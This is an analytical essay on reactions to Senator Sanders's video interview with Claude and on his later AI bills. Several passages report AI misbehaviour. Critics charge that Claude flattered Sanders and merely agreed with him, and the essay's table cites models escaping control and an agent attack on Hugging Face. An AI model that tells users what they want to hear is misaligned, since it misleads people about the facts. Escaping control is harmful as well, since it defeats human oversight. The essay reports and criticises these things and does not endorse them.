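Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who share Sanders's distrust of the industry. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google. She says Google fired her for raising concerns about discrimination at work and writing about the dangers of large language models. She quoted Sanders's post on X and wrote that "at this point, Bernie's job seems to be lobbying for Anthropic." His supporters attacked her for it. In a later post on the social network Mastodon, she wrote that privacy in AI was "a real problem" but called what was going on a "corporate psyop", slang for a psychological manipulation campaign.

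Her charge is partly persuasive. The video was very good publicity for Anthropic, because millions of people saw Claude come across as thoughtful while it mostly criticized a business model that Anthropic doesn't have. But Sanders used the conversation to argue for a halt to the data centers that Anthropic needs, which no lobbyist for the company would do.

A related complaint is that Sanders listens to people whose warnings make AI look more powerful than it is. The linguist Emily Bender, who wrote a well-known critique of language models with Gebru, hosts a podcast with the sociologist Alex Hanna. On 4 May, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticized a panel that Sanders had hosted on AI as an existential threat, calling it the latest stop on his "descent into doomerism." "Doomers" think that very advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Critics consider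 this view another form of hype, which draws attention away from harms people already suffer.

The complaint fits the panel better than the video. In the published parts of the interview, neither Sanders nor Claude mentions human extinction, and they spend most of their time on the kind of present harm that these critics want politicians to talk about. The critics could object to the choice to interview Claude as a witness, since it suggests that Claude has opinions and inside knowledge.

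### The defenders

Gizmodo credited Sanders with keeping data collection "front and center" and wrote that he was "clearly gearing up to take on privacy matters next." This defense works even if Claude is an unreliable source, but it depends on Sanders staying focused on privacy, which he mostly hasn't done. His major AI bills since then have dealt with data centers, the ownership of AI companies and superintelligence, with privacy as one concern among several.

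Bruce Schneier's readers objected to his remark that Claude is "actually pretty good on the issues", and not only because Claude knew whom it was talking to. One reader, Zed, thought the video would have been more credible without Claude's praise for Sanders. Another, lurker, asked whether Sanders had learned anything, whom he was trying to reach, and whether those people would believe any of it. A third argued that language models have no concept of truth, so everything they produce is "bullshit", even though much of it is accurate.

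Clive Robinson, a regular commenter, offered the term "soft bullshit" for speech produced without concern for truth but without intent to deceive. He credited it to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, but the distinction between soft and hard bullshit comes from a 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks and two colleagues at the University of Glasgow. They built on Frankfurt's idea that a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true.

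Schneier can accept all of this and keep his opinion, because how good an answer is on the issues depends on what it says, not on whether Claude believes it.

Hayward's New Statesman essay called the video "political theatre", almost as praise. He argued that most progressives had neglected AI, and that some mocked chatbots' spelling mistakes because they were really afraid of losing their jobs. He cited a March NBC poll in which only Iran and the Democratic Party were less popular than AI, and predicted a coalition of people angry about electricity prices, local construction and privacy. He conceded that the skeptics might be right about the technology, but thought this would make little difference to the politics because "the anger is already here." The November midterms supported his prediction, at least on data centers. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over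 AI, Demands Ban*, reports that voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting them.

In Forbes, Carvão wrote that Sanders spoke with "the cadence of a public servant", while RedState had thought he sounded like a man pretending to chair a hearing. Carvão used the interview to open an essay about how the data people leave behind in everyday life can influence what they buy, what they believe and how they vote. This was perhaps the most useful response to the interview, because the essay is about the data trade rather than the chatbot.

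The warmest defense appeared in The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders’s New, Necessary, Bold Act*, a profile published after Sanders announced his moratorium bill. It called the interview his "most noteworthy move" of the year and said he was trying to dramatize the technology by having it explain its own powers. It also said that Claude described how AI could eliminate Americans' jobs. This does not appear in the exchanges other outlets printed, though none of them printed the whole interview. The writer may have been remembering one of Sanders's speeches, since he often talks about jobs.

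### Where the parties mixed

People on both sides of American politics made fun of the video. The conservative outlet RedState mocked it, and Lorenz and Gebru criticized Sanders from the left. But RedState conceded that data collection raises real concerns, which is about as close as any conservative outlet came to endorsing what Claude said.

Conservatives have been much friendlier to Sanders's wider campaign on AI. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a columnist who describes himself as an advocate of limited government and free markets was surprised to agree with Sanders, though he was responding to an article Sanders wrote for The Guardian, not to the interview with Claude. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, have allied against data centers. Agreement about AI across party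 lines is well documented, but it isn't evidence that conservatives liked the video.

### No reply from Anthropic or Sanders

Neither Anthropic nor Sanders's office appears to have publicly answered the criticism. The Daily Dot, Gizmodo, Techdirt and Aiello don't quote a response from either or mention asking for one.

Sanders told The New Republic that he was not a Luddite, that he owned an iPhone and had ridden in a driverless car, and that he worried about young people whose closest friends are AI companions. Although talking to the magazine gave him a good opportunity to say whether his staff had primed Claude, the published profile includes nothing from him about Claude, how he prepared the video interview, or the charge that Claude was only agreeing with him.

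Anthropic's silence is easier to understand. If the company had stood by Claude's answers, reporters would have asked whether it also favored a moratorium on data centers. Disowning them would have meant telling customers that a senator's objection is enough to change Claude's advice.

### Why the posts can't stand in for the viewers

Aiello quotes six Reddit comments, and The Daily Dot shows five posts from X. Even if all eleven people had watched on YouTube, they would account for about one in 240,000 of the 2.6 million views recorded there by 24 March.

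The main problem is that these people weren't chosen at random, though their number is also small. They decided to post, and then a reporter decided that their posts were worth quoting. By contrast, a pollster who questioned 1,000 randomly chosen viewers would usually get within about three percentage points of the right answer.

A hypothetical example shows how badly posts can misrepresent viewers' opinions. Suppose 80% of 2.6 million viewers liked the video and the rest disliked it. If one in 10,000 of those who liked it posted about it, and one in 1,000 of those who disliked it did, there would be 208 favorable posts and 520 hostile ones. A reporter who read every post would find 71% of them hostile, even though most viewers liked the video.

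The published reactions could be biased in either direction. The Reddit users Aiello quotes were on forums devoted to Claude and its maker, where people know a lot about how chatbots give in to users, while Vox Populi's readers mostly admire Sanders. The Daily Dot reported that "some found the ad effective" but didn't quote any of them, perhaps because sincere praise is less interesting to screenshot.

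No pollster appears to have asked Americans about the video, and nobody seems to have published a systematic count of the comments under it. Polls about AI in general show that Sanders had a receptive audience, but not what that audience thought of Claude. Sanders cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their lives, while 34% thought the reverse. Gallup found that 70% oppose building AI data centers in their area.

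### From data centers to superintelligence

According to Sanders's office, the data center moratorium in the bill he announced in March would last until national safeguards ensured that AI was safe, that workers shared in the gains and that data centers didn't raise utility bills or harm the environment. The first condition includes privacy, along with health, civil rights and "the future of humanity". The House version followed on 24 June and would also stop companies from expanding their existing data centers, according to Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

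In June Sanders also introduced a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund, through a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, he said he had discussed public control with OpenAI's Sam Altman, who "was not enthusiastic."

By late summer Sanders had turned to superintelligence, AI that is smarter than any human. His August letter asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development and quoted each company's earlier promise to stop if its models became too dangerous. On 3 September he announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently. According to Axios, he was the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban. Twelve days later, CBS News' *Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater"* (2026) reported his view that AI's potential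 danger probably exceeds that of nuclear weapons.

Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the bill on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion is vague, since computers already outperform people at many mental tasks and a regulator would need to know which ones count. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to release such systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to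 pass in a Republican Congress.

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence. His statement is much closer to an admission against interest than anything Claude told Sanders, because he knows the work from the inside and could lose his job for speaking out.

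In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". By then he had argued many times for slowing AI down, using different evidence each time.

| Date (2026) | What Sanders did | What he cited | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Announced the data center moratorium bill | A 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and remarks by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei | Office of Senator Bernie Sanders |
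| 10 August | Asked three companies to pause | New viruses made with AI, models that escaped control and the companies' own promises | Sanders |
| 3 September | Announced the superintelligence ban | An attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face | Axios |
| Early December | Declared a national emergency | Technology outages and warnings from AI researchers and executives | Giella |

Claude does not appear in the third column. The omission is most significant in the March release, which came less than a week after the interview. In that release, Sanders listed people in the industry who had said they might support slowing down, and quoted Anthropic's chief executive.

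### Whether the video had a part in it

Sanders had backed the moratorium since December 2025, so the video can't have given him the idea. He was also already campaigning on AI in the Senate, where he said on 25 February that AI and robotics were the start of the most profound technological revolution in history (Congressional Record, 2026). Portuondo and Davidson (2026) write in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez to unveil data center moratorium bill* that he had been teasing the bill "for weeks". It is more likely that he made the video partly to prepare an audience for a bill he already had.

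The video could still have helped Sanders afterward by winning over a colleague or making him better known as a critic of AI. A senator or representative who signed on to one of the bills could say whether the video persuaded them. Sanders's staff could release figures on how many people joined his mailing list or wrote to Congress after watching it, compared with his other AI videos. Dated drafts of the September bill could show what his staff were reading when they wrote it. None of this evidence appears to be public.

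The video's effect on public opinion would be harder to trace. Support for restricting data centers grew during 2026, but electricity bills and news about AI systems escaping control also increased, and The New Republic notes that communities were fighting data centers before Sanders took up the issue. Comparing polls from before and after 19 March would not isolate the video's effect from these other factors.

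An experiment could measure how the interview affected opinions on privacy law and a moratorium. Researchers would randomly assign people to watch the interview, a video of Sanders making the same claims by himself, or something unrelated, then ask all three groups about both policies. Comparing the first two groups would show what Claude added, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of Sanders's claims alone. A fourth group could watch the interview after reading a short explanation of sycophancy, to test whether the critics' main point changes anyone's mind.

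The closest parallel to the interview in Sanders's later speeches came in December, when he urged Congress to stand up to the "hundreds of millions of dollars" that technology companies spend on campaigns and lobbying. He had similarly told Claude in March that such spending would block safeguards, but he brought that argument to the interview himself, and Claude only agreed with it.
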